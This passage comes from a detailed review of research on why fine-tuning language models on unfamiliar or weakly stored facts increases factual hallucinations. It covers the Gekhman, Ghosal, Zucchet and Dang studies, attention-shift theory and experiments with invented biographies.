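| The 7 unseen relations | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

On the unseen relations, the formula predicts 39.4% accuracy for a model that has fitted only known facts and 33.2% for one that has fitted only unknown facts. The base model knew a similar share of the answers in both tests (65% for the unseen relations and 67% for the trained ones), so the effect is not smaller on the unseen relations because the model had fewer facts to lose. Fine-tuning on known facts also helped less here, which makes sense if part of what the model learns is specific to the kinds of question it is trained on.

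The seven "unseen" relations include "Who founded X?", which is similar to a relation in the training set, "Where was X founded?". The founder relation supplies only 466 of the 5,848 test questions, so this similarity could have inflated the effect slightly but not produced it.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a later study on a dataset of biographies, also found that the damage was worst for the type of knowledge that contained the new facts, with some spillover to other types. A small type consisting entirely of unknown facts was more disruptive than one that mixed known and unknown facts. The 2024 experiment could not have detected this difference, because Gekhman and colleagues gave every relation in a set the same proportion of unknown facts.

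Gekhman and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy on unseen relations supports the original conjecture. If learning where one obscure place is located makes a model worse at saying who founded an unrelated company, they reason, the model has probably learned a general behavior of producing answers that its own knowledge does not support. Their case is weakened by a difference in the questions. Gao and Schulman worried about guesses on questions the model cannot answer, whereas the errors here are on questions the base model could answer. A habit of guessing would not by itself cause these errors, because the model would also have to stop using what it knows.

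Kaplan and colleagues favor a rival explanation, interference, in which the updates that store a new fact disturb existing facts about similar subjects. The results on unseen relations don't rule this out, because both the unseen and the training relations include companies, creative works and places as subjects. New facts about one company could therefore disturb old facts about another, even when the questions are different. Interference would also explain why the damage was smaller on the unseen relations, if stored facts overlap less when they concern different relations. A habit the model had learned mainly for the question formats in its training would produce the same pattern, so the 2024 results fit both accounts.

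## June 2024: training on less popular facts makes stored facts harder to extract

The errors that Gekhman and colleagues measured could come from a habit of answering without using stored knowledge, or from damage to that knowledge. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, ICML 2024), which appeared a month after their experiment, proposes a mechanism for the habit. A model asked for an obscure person's occupation can use what it has stored about that person, or it can give a word associated with occupations in general, such as "actor". Ghosal and colleagues call the second response a shortcut and argue that the choice of training facts determines how heavily a fine-tuned model relies on it.

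Schulman had blamed hallucination on fine-tuning with facts the model had never learned. Ghosal and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could do harm even if every training fact were true and had occurred in pretraining, but some had occurred only rarely.

### A small artificial language

The researchers needed to know how often a model had seen each fact, which is impractical for a real language model. They built an artificial language in which every subject, relation and answer is a single token and every pretraining sentence is a fact triplet. They drew the relations uniformly and the subjects by Zipf's law, which makes an item's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α. When α is 1, the tenth most common subject appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A larger α makes the distribution more skewed.

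In fine-tuning, each relation had a new token that had never occurred in pretraining and stood for the question format. For example, the model had seen something like "Matty Blair, plays, soccer" in pretraining and now had to complete "Matty Blair, which sport?" with "soccer". Every fact in the fine-tuning and test sets had already appeared in pretraining.

Fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave about 10 percentage points higher test accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap doubled when the researchers extended the test from the top 5% of subjects to the top 10%, and it persisted as they added less popular subjects. Raising α widened the gap, and lowering α largely closed it. Longer pretraining also narrowed it, because even the rare facts then occurred often enough for the model to store them well. The gap should matter in practice because real pretraining is usually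 about one pass over very varied text, so many facts occur only a few times.

The gap appeared even when the pretrained model could complete every fact in the original format, so missing knowledge in the ordinary sense can't explain it. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a model knows some facts better than others, and that how well it knows a fact changes the effect of training on it. The 2024 Google experiment supports this conclusion, since training only on WeaklyKnown facts also lowered accuracy.

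### How one question can change the answers to others

Ghosal and colleagues looked for the cause in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cut down to a single layer. Its attention step sets how much weight each token in the prompt gets when the network predicts the next one. The prompt here has only two tokens, the subject and the question token, and their weights add up to 1. Each token also supplies a score for every possible answer, and the model combines them:

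score of an answer = (weight on subject × subject's score for it) + (weight on question × question token's score for it)

The model gives the answer with the highest total score. The matrix W_V holds the scores and the matrix W_KQ sets the attention, so what the model has stored is separate from how much it uses it.

The question token is new at fine-tuning, so anything the model knows about a particular subject has to come from the subject's scores. Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact with subject s, relation r and answer a as

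S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where φ turns a token into a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's position. The formula therefore picks one entry out of W_V, the subject's score for the right answer. The researchers prove that after one pass of pretraining, salience is at least some constant times the number of times the fact occurred, provided that the subject doesn't occur too much more often in other facts.

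Suppose that there are only two sports, and that the question token gives soccer a score of 2 and tennis a score of 1 because soccer is the more common answer. A famous tennis player's name gives tennis a score of 4, an obscure player's name gives it 1.5, and both give soccer 0. If attention is split evenly between the question token and the name, tennis has the higher weighted total for both players, at 2.5 to 1 for the famous one and 1.25 to 1 for the obscure one. If the weight on the name falls to 30%, tennis still leads by 1.9 to 1.4 for the famous player but trails by 1.15 to 1.4 for the obscure one. The model gets the obscure player's sport wrong once the weight on the name falls below 40%, but the famous player's only below 20%.

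W_V is unchanged, so the model still stores the obscure player's sport and would output it again if attention returned to an even split. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen under mild assumptions. They connect it to experiments in which researchers found the right answer in a model's internal activity even though its output was wrong.

The next step is to find which training examples move attention away from the subject. Roughly, training shifts attention towards whichever token gave the right answer more support. Two quantities measure this:

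s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

p_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(p)

Here p is the question token and f is the list of probabilities the model currently gives to all possible next tokens. The value s_rel is the subject's score for the right answer minus the average of all the subject's scores, weighted by f, and p_rel is the same difference for the question token. The update moves attention from the subject to the question token if s_rel − p_rel is negative, and to the subject if it is positive.

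The shift affects every question about the same relation, because the network computes the two weights by comparing a number for the subject with a number for the question token, and the question token's number is the same for every subject. When an update on one athlete raises that number, the weight on every other athlete's name falls. One update makes little difference, but thousands in the same direction can add up.

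In the example with two sports, training moves attention to whichever token gives the right answer the larger lead over the wrong one. The question token scores soccer 1 higher than tennis. Training on an obscure soccer player whose name gives soccer a score of 0.5 therefore moves attention to the question token, including for tennis players. Training on a famous soccer player whose name gives soccer a score of 4 moves attention to the subject, which is why strongly stored facts can undo the harm from weakly stored ones.

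Low salience alone does not make a training example harmful. For an obscure tennis player, the question token gives the wrong answer a higher score than tennis, so the update moves attention to the subject even if the name gives tennis only a small score. Ghosal and colleagues emphasize salience, but their condition implies that the harmful examples are weakly stored facts whose answers the question words already suggest.

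### What the one-layer model leaves out

The researchers tested the theory by training a one-layer transformer on their artificial language. Attention hardly moved at first because the scores were still small. Once the model had learned the facts, attention shifted almost entirely to the question token, and accuracy fell steeply. The damage also came late in the Google experiment. But early stopping would have prevented this collapse, so the collapse does not directly model a gap that remains after early stopping.

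The analysis leaves out several features of real transformers: many layers, many attention heads per layer, feed-forward layers, and names and questions that usually span several tokens. It also gives every token a completely separate representation, so learning a fact about one subject cannot disturb the scores of another. This assumption rules out interference between similar subjects, the explanation that Kaplan and colleagues favor. The theory shows that a model can lose access to facts it still holds, but not that this happens in a large model.

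The theory also has trouble explaining why, in the Google experiment, the damage reached kinds of question that the model had not trained on. In the simplified model each relation has its own question token, so a shift of attention on questions about sport would not affect questions about authors. The theory might still explain the damage. Ghosal and colleagues note that their argument holds whenever the last token of the prompt is not specific to the subject, and in real prompts that token is often a question mark or a label such as "Answer:", which questions of every kind share.

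### Changing only the popularity

To test the idea in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues used PopQA and its popularity scores. For training, they kept only the questions about countries, sports and occupations that had the most common answer for each relation (USA, soccer and actor). They split these questions into a more popular half and a less popular half. Both halves have the same relations and answers, so only the subjects differ.

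| Question | Answer | Subject's popularity | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what country is Chrysler? | USA | 55,586 | Popular |
| In what country is Robinson? | USA | 142 | Unpopular |
| What sport does Matty Blair play? | Soccer | 50,643 | Popular |
| What sport does Patrick Edema play? | Soccer | 46 | Unpopular |
| What is Vanessa Angel's occupation? | Actor | 157,667 | Popular |
| What is Edwin Wallock's occupation? | Actor | 68 | Unpopular |

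The test contained only questions with other answers, so a model that had merely learned to say "soccer" whenever a question mentioned sport would score zero.

The base model scored 20.1% when prompted without solved examples. It scored 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the unpopular half. The training answers were the same, yet the scores differed by 7.1 points.

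Both kinds of fine-tuning raised accuracy greatly, so training on unpopular facts did harm only in comparison with training on popular ones. We also can't tell whether it made the model miss any questions it could have answered before. The 20.1% probably understates what the base model knew, because the prompt had no solved examples. Ghosal and colleagues write that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts makes a model miss questions that it "could otherwise get right", but in this test "otherwise" means after training on better-known facts.

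The two models did about equally well on the most popular 20% of the test questions, and the gap widened as the researchers added less popular ones. This counts against the explanation that a model does best on questions resembling its training set. In that case, training on popular subjects would have helped most on popular test questions, and training on unpopular subjects would have worked better for the rest. The pattern fits the theory that weakly stored facts are the first to be lost when attention shifts away from the subject. It also resembles the results with mixed training sets in the Google experiment, where accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown questions than on HighlyKnown ones.

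Ghosal and colleagues then measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject's name in each layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Beyond the first few layers, this attention was markedly weaker in the model trained on unpopular subjects than in the model trained on popular ones. The theory predicts this result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether forcing attention back to the name would restore the right answers.

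The design has two weaknesses. Obscure names are often ambiguous ("In what country is Robinson?" has several reasonable answers), so the unpopular half may contain more bad questions. The training answers are also exactly the ones someone would guess from the question without knowing the subject. By the sign condition, weakly stored facts should do the most harm in this case, so the result may overstate the effect for a training set with a normal range of answers.

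### Three benchmarks and two models

The researchers then used ordinary question sets, namely PopQA, part of EntityQuestions, and the history questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, an open model of the same size. For PopQA and EntityQuestions, they ranked the training questions by how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. MMLU questions don't have a single subject, so they used the base model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns an example a lower probability, and treated low-loss questions as familiar.

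Training on the popular half beat training on the unpopular half by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. The MMLU scores in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* are:

| Fine-tuning set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most familiar questions | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Least familiar questions | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| All questions | 58.8% | 67.4% |

Ghosal and colleagues write that training on the least familiar questions did "7-10%" worse than training on either of the other sets. This matches the differences for Mistral, which are 9.3 and 8.0 percentage points, but the differences for Llama are only 5.8 and 3.2 points. The range doesn't fit the relative losses in accuracy either, which are 9.4% and 5.4% for Llama and 13.5% and 11.9% for Mistral. Training on the least familiar questions still did worse in both models, and the reported uncertainties are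 half a point or less, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

A question can have a high loss because its topic is obscure, but also because it is badly worded or has a wrong reference answer. The MMLU result is therefore less clearly about popularity than the other two results.

Training on a randomly chosen half of the data gave clearly better results on PopQA and EntityQuestions than training on the unpopular half, and only slightly worse results than training on the popular half. Including some well-known facts was enough to prevent most of the loss. The theory accounts for this, since each strongly stored fact moves attention back to the subject for every question about that relation. Similarly, in the Google experiment, a natural mix of grades did about as well at the best epoch as a set of only MaybeKnown facts.

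Models trained on only the best-known part of the data matched or beat models trained on all of it, by 2.6 points for Llama on MMLU and 1.3 for Mistral. These figures are better evidence that obscure facts do harm than the larger gaps between models trained on the popular and unpopular halves. A model trained only on obscure facts may do badly only because it never practiced retrieving facts it had stored well. That explanation doesn't apply when the training set also contains the familiar questions, and the remaining loss is small.

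### After early stopping

The gaps remained after a fairly thorough search for better training settings. The researchers tuned the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights from growing large) and stopping point separately for each model and fine-tuning set. They also tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA always did better on the validation questions, so the reported results come from LoRA models, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had updated all the weights.

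This seems to conflict with their finding that unknown facts did little harm before the model had learned them, but most of the conflict disappears when we compare similar training sets. The unpopular half contains no popular subjects, so its nearest counterpart is the Google set made up entirely of unknown facts. At its best epoch, the model trained on that set scored 3 to 6 points lower than models trained only on HighlyKnown or only on MaybeKnown facts, which is close to the gaps on PopQA and EntityQuestions. Models trained on mixed sets did well under early stopping in both studies. Early stopping seems to protect a model whose training data include a reasonable number of well-known facts, but it can't make up for their absence.

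The two studies also scored answers differently, so their accuracy levels are not comparable. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match with one reference answer. Ghosal and colleagues were more lenient and counted a response as right if any of several correct answers appeared anywhere in its first ten tokens.

### Unpopular is not the same as unknown

A subject's popularity is the same for every model, so it doesn't determine which facts a particular model lacks. A model may have stored a fact about an unpopular subject because the fact appeared often in its training data, and it may lack a fact about a celebrity.

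In the artificial language, Ghosal and colleagues could distinguish rare facts from unknown ones because they controlled pretraining and could check that the model had stored the rare facts. Their conference abstract also refers to fine-tuning a model on "less popular knowledge it already knows", but they did not ask the real models, Llama and Mistral, the training questions before fine-tuning and sort the questions by whether the models answered correctly.

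Many of the unpopular facts were probably unknown to the models. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports accuracy on the 4,000 least popular of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions. An open model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% of them correctly, and a much larger version of GPT-3 answered only 19%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are newer, but probably neither could answer most such questions. So the unpopular half of the PopQA training data probably included both facts the models had stored weakly and facts they had not stored at all, in unknown proportions.

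In the controlled test, the training answers are the most common ones for their questions, so a model that had never heard of Patrick Edema would still often guess that he plays soccer. Under its generous rule, SliCK would probably have graded many of these facts as known.

The simulation and the theory therefore provide the evidence that some true facts are worse training examples than others, even when the model has seen them before and can retrieve them. The experiments on real models show that obscure subjects make worse training data than famous ones. This is useful to developers, but it does not distinguish between Ghosal's explanation and Schulman's.

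### What Wikipedia page views miss

PopQA measures a fact's popularity by the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article. Ghosal and colleagues use this measure as a proxy for how often the model saw the fact in pretraining, because outsiders cannot count that for Llama or Mistral.

Popularity is a reasonable stand-in for frequency in the training data across entities as a whole, but a much worse one for obscure entities. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the popularity of 525 concepts with their frequency in The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, and finds a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people,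 places, organizations, works and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a model whose training data is all public. The rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76 overall. Among the rarest 200 entities of each type it averaged 0.10, and for people and places it was nearly zero.

The overall figure also somewhat overstates how well the two measures agree, because Mozafari and colleagues chose the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type and left out the middle, where the measures would disagree more often about an entity's group. Page views can separate Chrysler from Robinson, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure athletes a model has read more about.

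Page views also measure the popularity of the subject, not of the particular fact. Vanessa Angel's article has the same number of views whether the question is about her occupation or her birthplace, but texts that mention her presumably give her occupation far more often. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tested how much this matters. They trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia with every mention of every entity labeled, so they could count the passages that contained both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question. This count tracked the accuracy of their 1-billion-weight model better than the subject's page views did, and the same was true for models trained on broader collections of text. Ghosal's own theorem also depends on how often the whole fact occurs, and it gives no guarantee for a subject that appears very often in other contexts.

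*When Not to Trust Language Models* found no link between popularity and accuracy on country questions and only a weak one on sport questions, probably because models can often guess those answers. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to what the model has stored for two of the three relations in the controlled test.

These errors would mostly shrink the measured gaps between the popular and unpopular halves, so the real effect of weak storage could be larger than measured. They would not create a gap on their own, but other features of obscure subjects, such as ambiguous names, could, and page views cannot separate their effects from that of weak storage.

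Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure popularity differently in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, by how many facts share the same answer. Patrick Edema's sport would be popular by that measure, because many people play soccer, but very unpopular by page views. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 31 billion weights on deliberately false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and checked which other facts the models then got wrong. Popular facts were damaged more than rare ones, seemingly the opposite of Ghosal's result. Besides the different measure of popularity, their training facts contradicted what the models had stored, whereas all of Ghosal's were true. They suggest that the two kinds of loss have different causes. Obscure facts may fade because training does little to preserve them, while popular ones may change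 because they conflict directly with the new answers.

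## Experiments with invented biographies, 2025

Both 2024 studies had to infer what their large models knew, Gekhman and colleagues from 170 answers to each question and Ghosal and colleagues from Wikipedia page views. Two 2025 studies used invented people instead. No base model can have been trained on facts about them, so the experimenter controls which facts a model is trained on before fine-tuning and which appear only during fine-tuning.

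### The case for and against invented facts

Both studies adapted a dataset from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which contains short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied at MIT. A program drew almost every detail at random, independently of the others, and wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates. Lucky guesses are therefore rare, since a person's name gives no clue to where they studied.

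The worry about invented facts that led Gekhman and colleagues to use only real ones depends on whether the experimenter invents the subject or the answer. A fact about an invented subject, such as a country that doesn't exist, resembles few of the new facts in real fine-tuning data, which usually concern people and places mentioned at least briefly in the model's earlier training data. An invented answer for a real subject, such as a new capital for France, contradicts something the model has stored, so learning it changes an existing fact instead of adding a new one.

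Both 2025 studies used invented people, so their training facts don't contradict what the model already knows, but there is still a concern that the setup is unrealistic. One of the two also repeated its experiment with real questions, which helps address that concern.

### How a small model learns about people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch solely on biographies of 64,000 invented people, in *How do language models learn facts?* The model had 8 layers and 44 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city, in random order. Training ran for 16,000 updates of 128 biographies each, so each person appeared about 32 times, nearly always in new wording.

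The researchers wrote 25 templates for each attribute and, for each person, kept 5 of them out of training. They tested the model on those 5, so it couldn't score well by reciting a memorized sentence. Because each sentence puts the name and the attribute before the answer, the researchers could measure knowledge from how well the model predicted the answer, without first teaching it to respond to questions.

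The researchers' main measure was the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose there are 100 possible majors, all equally common. A model that knows the list but nothing about the person should give each major 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.6. The researchers call this the no-knowledge baseline. A loss below it means the model knows something about individuals, while a loss above it means the model is confident without reason. For example, if the model puts 90% on one major for a person it knows nothing about and splits the rest evenly, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100 and its average loss will be about 6.8.

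Learning went through three phases:

- The model quickly learned which answers occur and how often, and reached the no-knowledge baseline.
- Its loss then stayed at that level for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
- Finally it began to learn which answers went with which person.

The plateau lasts until the model learns to attend to the person's name when predicting the answer, which it must do to recall a fact. Before then, errors in the answer hardly change how the model processes the name, so it learns little about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

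As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it became overconfident about people who were not in its training set. The researchers tested it on 16,000 such people, and its loss on them rose above the no-knowledge baseline. This happened in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Gao's perfect imitator would have reproduced the spread of possible answers, giving each major a 1% probability. The real network did worse because it favored particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about people who were not in its training set than about those who were, so its confidence carried some information about whether it knew the answer.

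Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts therefore can't be the only reason models confidently make things up. A model can already do this before fine-tuning, though John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg blamed the behavior on supervised training. How much fine-tuning adds to it still has to be measured.

### Teaching the model new people

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people only. Its recall of the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred updates. Much of the drop had happened by about the hundredth update, when the model had learned very little about the new people. With 4,000 new people and 128 biographies per update, a hundred updates cover only about three biographies per person. The drop was larger when there were more new people. The loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of their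 facts right. With much longer training, it did learn the facts about the new people.

Zucchet and colleagues link the speed of the collapse to the model's overconfidence. The model starts out confident and wrong about each new person, and correcting this takes many updates, which damage what it had already stored.

In Google's 2024 experiments with mixed training sets, unknown facts did almost no harm until the model had learned them, whereas here the harm came first. The closest 2024 counterpart is the set with only unknown facts, because the new biographies also contained nothing familiar, but PaLM 2-S lost accuracy much more slowly on that set. The small model had been trained on only one kind of text, so everything it knew was similar to what it now had to learn. Its fine-tuning learning rate was also three times Google's. Chang and colleagues had earlier added facts to a large language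 model's training and found more gradual forgetting. The 2025 researchers attribute their own model's faster forgetting to a larger change in the training data.

Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people back into the fine-tuning data, helped the model recover the old facts later in training but did not fully prevent their loss. The study's main text says that replay partly reduced the early collapse, but a figure caption says that it did not.

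The collapse did not happen when the researchers fine-tuned on people who were already in the pretraining data. They pretrained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom were "celebrities" that appeared eight times as often as the others (roughly 89 biographies each, compared with 11). The model answered correctly for the celebrities and about half the time for the rest. Fine-tuning on the less common people raised accuracy on that group from 50% to nearly 70%, with no sudden loss elsewhere.

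This fits Ghosal's result, in which fine-tuning on unpopular facts worked less well than fine-tuning on popular ones but better than no fine-tuning. Zucchet's test includes people from the fine-tuning set, so the gain partly reflects learning those people's facts rather than better recall of other facts.

### Where the damage occurs in the small model

Ghosal and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning can shift attention away from the subject while leaving the stored facts intact. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by tracking their model's attention to names during fine-tuning on new people. The attention patterns barely changed while recall collapsed.

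They suspected the feed-forward layers instead. These come between the attention steps and process each token separately, and earlier research suggests they work like a lookup table, with names as keys and facts as entries. To see whether such a table could fail on its own, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer and no attention to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values, then trained it on new pairs. It forgot old pairs the way the language model had forgotten facts about people, and replay helped in the same way.

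The toy network shows that new entries can corrupt old ones without any change in attention. The transformer's stable attention patterns make it more likely that the same thing happened there, but they do not prove it. The experiment also differs from supervised fine-tuning as developers practice it. The fine-tuning data had the same biography format as the pretraining data, so the model never had to learn to answer questions. It was therefore unlikely to learn a habit of answering without the relevant knowledge, and damage to stored facts was the more expected outcome.

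### One unfamiliar attribute

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, by Renfei Dang, Peng Hu and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei, came out in November 2025 and appeared in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026. The team started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open base model with 1.5 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They invented 3,000 people with English first names and Chinese surnames, such as Darreus Hsiao, and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. The 50 majors and 50 universities were real.

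The team split the invented people into three groups of 1,000. One group stayed unknown to the model. The model learned about the other two through continued pretraining, which is further training on plain text. The text here was biographies, with sentences such as "Hannalee Sui participated in Accounting-related research." One of these two groups supplied the known facts for fine-tuning, with 50 rewordings of each biography. The other supplied the test questions, with between 5 and 50 rewordings of each biography to imitate the uneven familiarity of real facts.

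The team then fine-tuned on questions such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", updating all the weights for three epochs. The comparison model trained only on known facts. In each of four other models, the team replaced all the training facts for one attribute with facts about the unknown people and left the other three attributes alone. Scoring was by exact match. (Accuracy on the trained attribute is on held-out people; the right-hand column is for real EntityQuestions facts, on which the comparison model scored 19.9%.)

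| Attribute with unknown facts | Accuracy on that attribute, all facts known | Accuracy on that attribute, its facts unknown | Average change on the other three, in points | Accuracy on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | −1.7 | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | −1.7 | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | −1.0 | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | −1.6 | 14.3% |

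In every case, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts. It lost little on the other attributes, probably because their training questions were still all about known people. Accuracy on real questions had no such protection and fell by an average of 3.5 points, or nearly a fifth. Dang and colleagues ran the main tests on three other models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found the same pattern.

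Experimenters can control which invented facts a model reads but not which ones it learns. The comparison model got only 54% of the invented test facts right on average, although the team describe all of them as known. Some of the errors they count as hallucinations may therefore be on facts that the model never stored well, like errors on WeaklyKnown questions in the Google experiment. This does not invalidate the comparisons between models, since all of them were given the same test.

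The comparison model's 19.9% accuracy on real questions is harder to explain, because the team drew these 1,000 questions only from the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown grades. The Google models did far better on questions of these grades. Perhaps continued pretraining on invented people, or fine-tuning only on questions about them, had already caused most of the loss. The further drop from the unknown facts therefore came on top of a much larger loss, which the experiment did not set out to measure.

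### The same test with real facts

To check whether the results depended on using invented people, Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with EntityQuestions. They used SliCK to grade how well Qwen2.5-1.5B knew each fact, then chose four relations with many HighlyKnown and Unknown facts: capitals, occupations, headquarters and the languages of written works. They trained the model on 500 questions per relation, again using only Unknown facts for one relation at a time.

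| Loss of accuracy, relative to training on known facts | Invented people | Real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribute or relation | 54% | 37% |
| The other three | 3% | 3% |
| Separate set of real questions | 18% | 7% |

The invented-people column averages the losses in the previous table. The losses rank in the same order in both columns, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that invented facts might behave differently. But two of the three losses are much smaller with real facts. The invented facts may be more fragile because the model learned them in one short round of training just before fine-tuning, whereas it learned the real facts in pretraining, from far more varied text. However, the two experiments also used different relations and amounts of data, and the losses with real facts varied a lot between relations.

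The real-fact version also brings back the uncertainty that inventing people was meant to remove, because SliCK can be wrong about whether the model knows a fact. Each version avoids the other's weakness, so their agreement on the direction of the effect is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Feeding the same facts in as plain text

The harm also appeared without supervised fine-tuning, when Dang and colleagues joined the question-answer pairs end to end and trained the model on them as ordinary text in a second round of continued pretraining. They tested the model with five solved examples in the prompt.

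With the original settings, the damage was fairly mild. Unknown birth years lowered birth-year accuracy from 65.5% to 56.0%. When the team cut the batch size from 16 to 1, so that the model made many more updates on the same data, unknown birth years lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 1.9%. Using ten times as much data had a similar effect. Unknown universities then lowered accuracy on universities from 66.4% to 1.4%, no better than picking one of the 50 at random.

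The team conclude that the severity of the damage may have depended only on the number of updates. This fits the Google finding that harm grows as training on unknown facts continues. The result is also evidence that the question-and-answer format was not the only cause, since the same facts did the same kind of harm when presented as plain text. But that text still consisted of questions and answers, so the test does not show what unfamiliar facts in ordinary prose would do.

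### Does the overall share matter, or the share within one kind of fact?

The next test varied how much of one attribute was unknown. The team replaced 5, 10, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the attribute's known facts and kept the other three attributes entirely known. They did this in two ways. In one, the attribute's remaining known facts stayed in the training set. In the other, the team removed them, so that the attribute contained only unknown facts. With 1,000 training questions per attribute, the unknown share of the whole training set works out as follows:

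| Share of the attribute replaced | Unknown share of the whole set, remaining known facts kept | Unknown share of the whole set, remaining known facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

When the known facts stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply once most of the facts for the attribute were unknown. When the team removed the known facts, accuracy fell sharply even at the low replacement rates, where unknown facts made up only a few percent of the whole set. The same pattern held on the real questions.

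The unknown share of the whole training set is nearly the same in the two versions, so it can't explain the difference. Dang and colleagues conclude that the overall proportion of new facts matters less than how unfamiliar a single kind of fact is. A few dozen questions about an attribute for which the model has no familiar examples can do more harm than several hundred unfamiliar questions mixed in with familiar ones.

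Removing the known facts also means the model gets no practice in answering that kind of question from what it knows, and this alone might lower accuracy on the attribute. A training set that left out the attribute altogether would show how much of the loss is due to missing practice, but the comparison doesn't include one. The results on real questions partly address this problem, because none of the models practiced those relations and the ones trained without known examples still did worse.

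This can be reconciled with the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024. Every relation in their fine-tuning sets had the same share of unknown facts, so they could not have seen the difference. Their regression also counted only the unknown facts that the model had fitted.

In the version that kept the known facts, the damage grew slowly at first and then steeply, which would also explain why the 2024 formula overstated the damage for mixed training sets and understated it for the all-unknown one. The formula's 8.3-point loss is therefore best read as an average for evenly mixed sets. If the new facts all belong to one topic, such as a company's new product line, the loss per fact could be much higher.

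### Reasoning about unfamiliar people

Most fine-tuning data asks a model to do something with facts, not just to state them. The team therefore wrote three reasoning tasks for each attribute, twelve in all:

- **Single:** find one fact about one person and take a simple step from it. "What field does Darreus Hsiao's major belong to?" has the worked answer that his major is Dentistry, which belongs to Medicine.
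- **Comparative:** do this for two people and compare them, for example to say who died first.
- **Novel:** apply an unusual rule, such as listing the odd-positioned letters in the name of a person's major.

The training answers spell out every step, so a model trained on an unknown person has to write that person's unfamiliar major before reaching the final answer. The comparison model trained on known people for all twelve reasoning tasks and for the plain questions. Each of twelve other models had the same training, except that one reasoning task used unknown people.

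Accuracy on the switched task always fell, but by very different amounts. It fell from 67.7% to 9.1% on the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death, but only from 91.4% to 84.9% on who died first. Part of this difference comes from guessing. A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and the four tasks with two possible answers had four of the five smallest drops. The scores probably understate the damage on these tasks.

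Scores on the other eleven tasks all moved by less than five points, and many rose slightly. The team report that accuracy fell more on the plain questions than on the other reasoning tasks, even though those tasks seem more closely related to the switched one. The detailed scores only weakly support this finding. On plain questions about the switched attribute, two of the twelve models lost 14.0 and 10.7 points, and both had a reasoning task about majors switched. The other ten moved by between −6.7 and +2.2 points. Accuracy on majors was also unstable across the whole experiment, ranging from 15.7% to 35.5%, compared with 29.7% for the comparison model. One of the larger drops came when the switched task concerned birth years.

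### Attention to the person's name

Dang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the model's attention. They measured its attention to the person's name when it was about to produce the first token of the fact, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where attention to names was strongest. As the share of an attribute's facts that were unknown rose, attention to names and accuracy both fell. They fell faster in the version of the test that removed the remaining known facts.

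This is what Ghosal's theory predicts, and the Nanjing team went a step further than Ghosal's group by intervening. They added a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_CE + 25 × L_KL

Here L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and L_KL measures how far the attention layers' outputs have moved from their values before fine-tuning. The penalty substantially reduced the damage on both the unknown attribute and the real questions.

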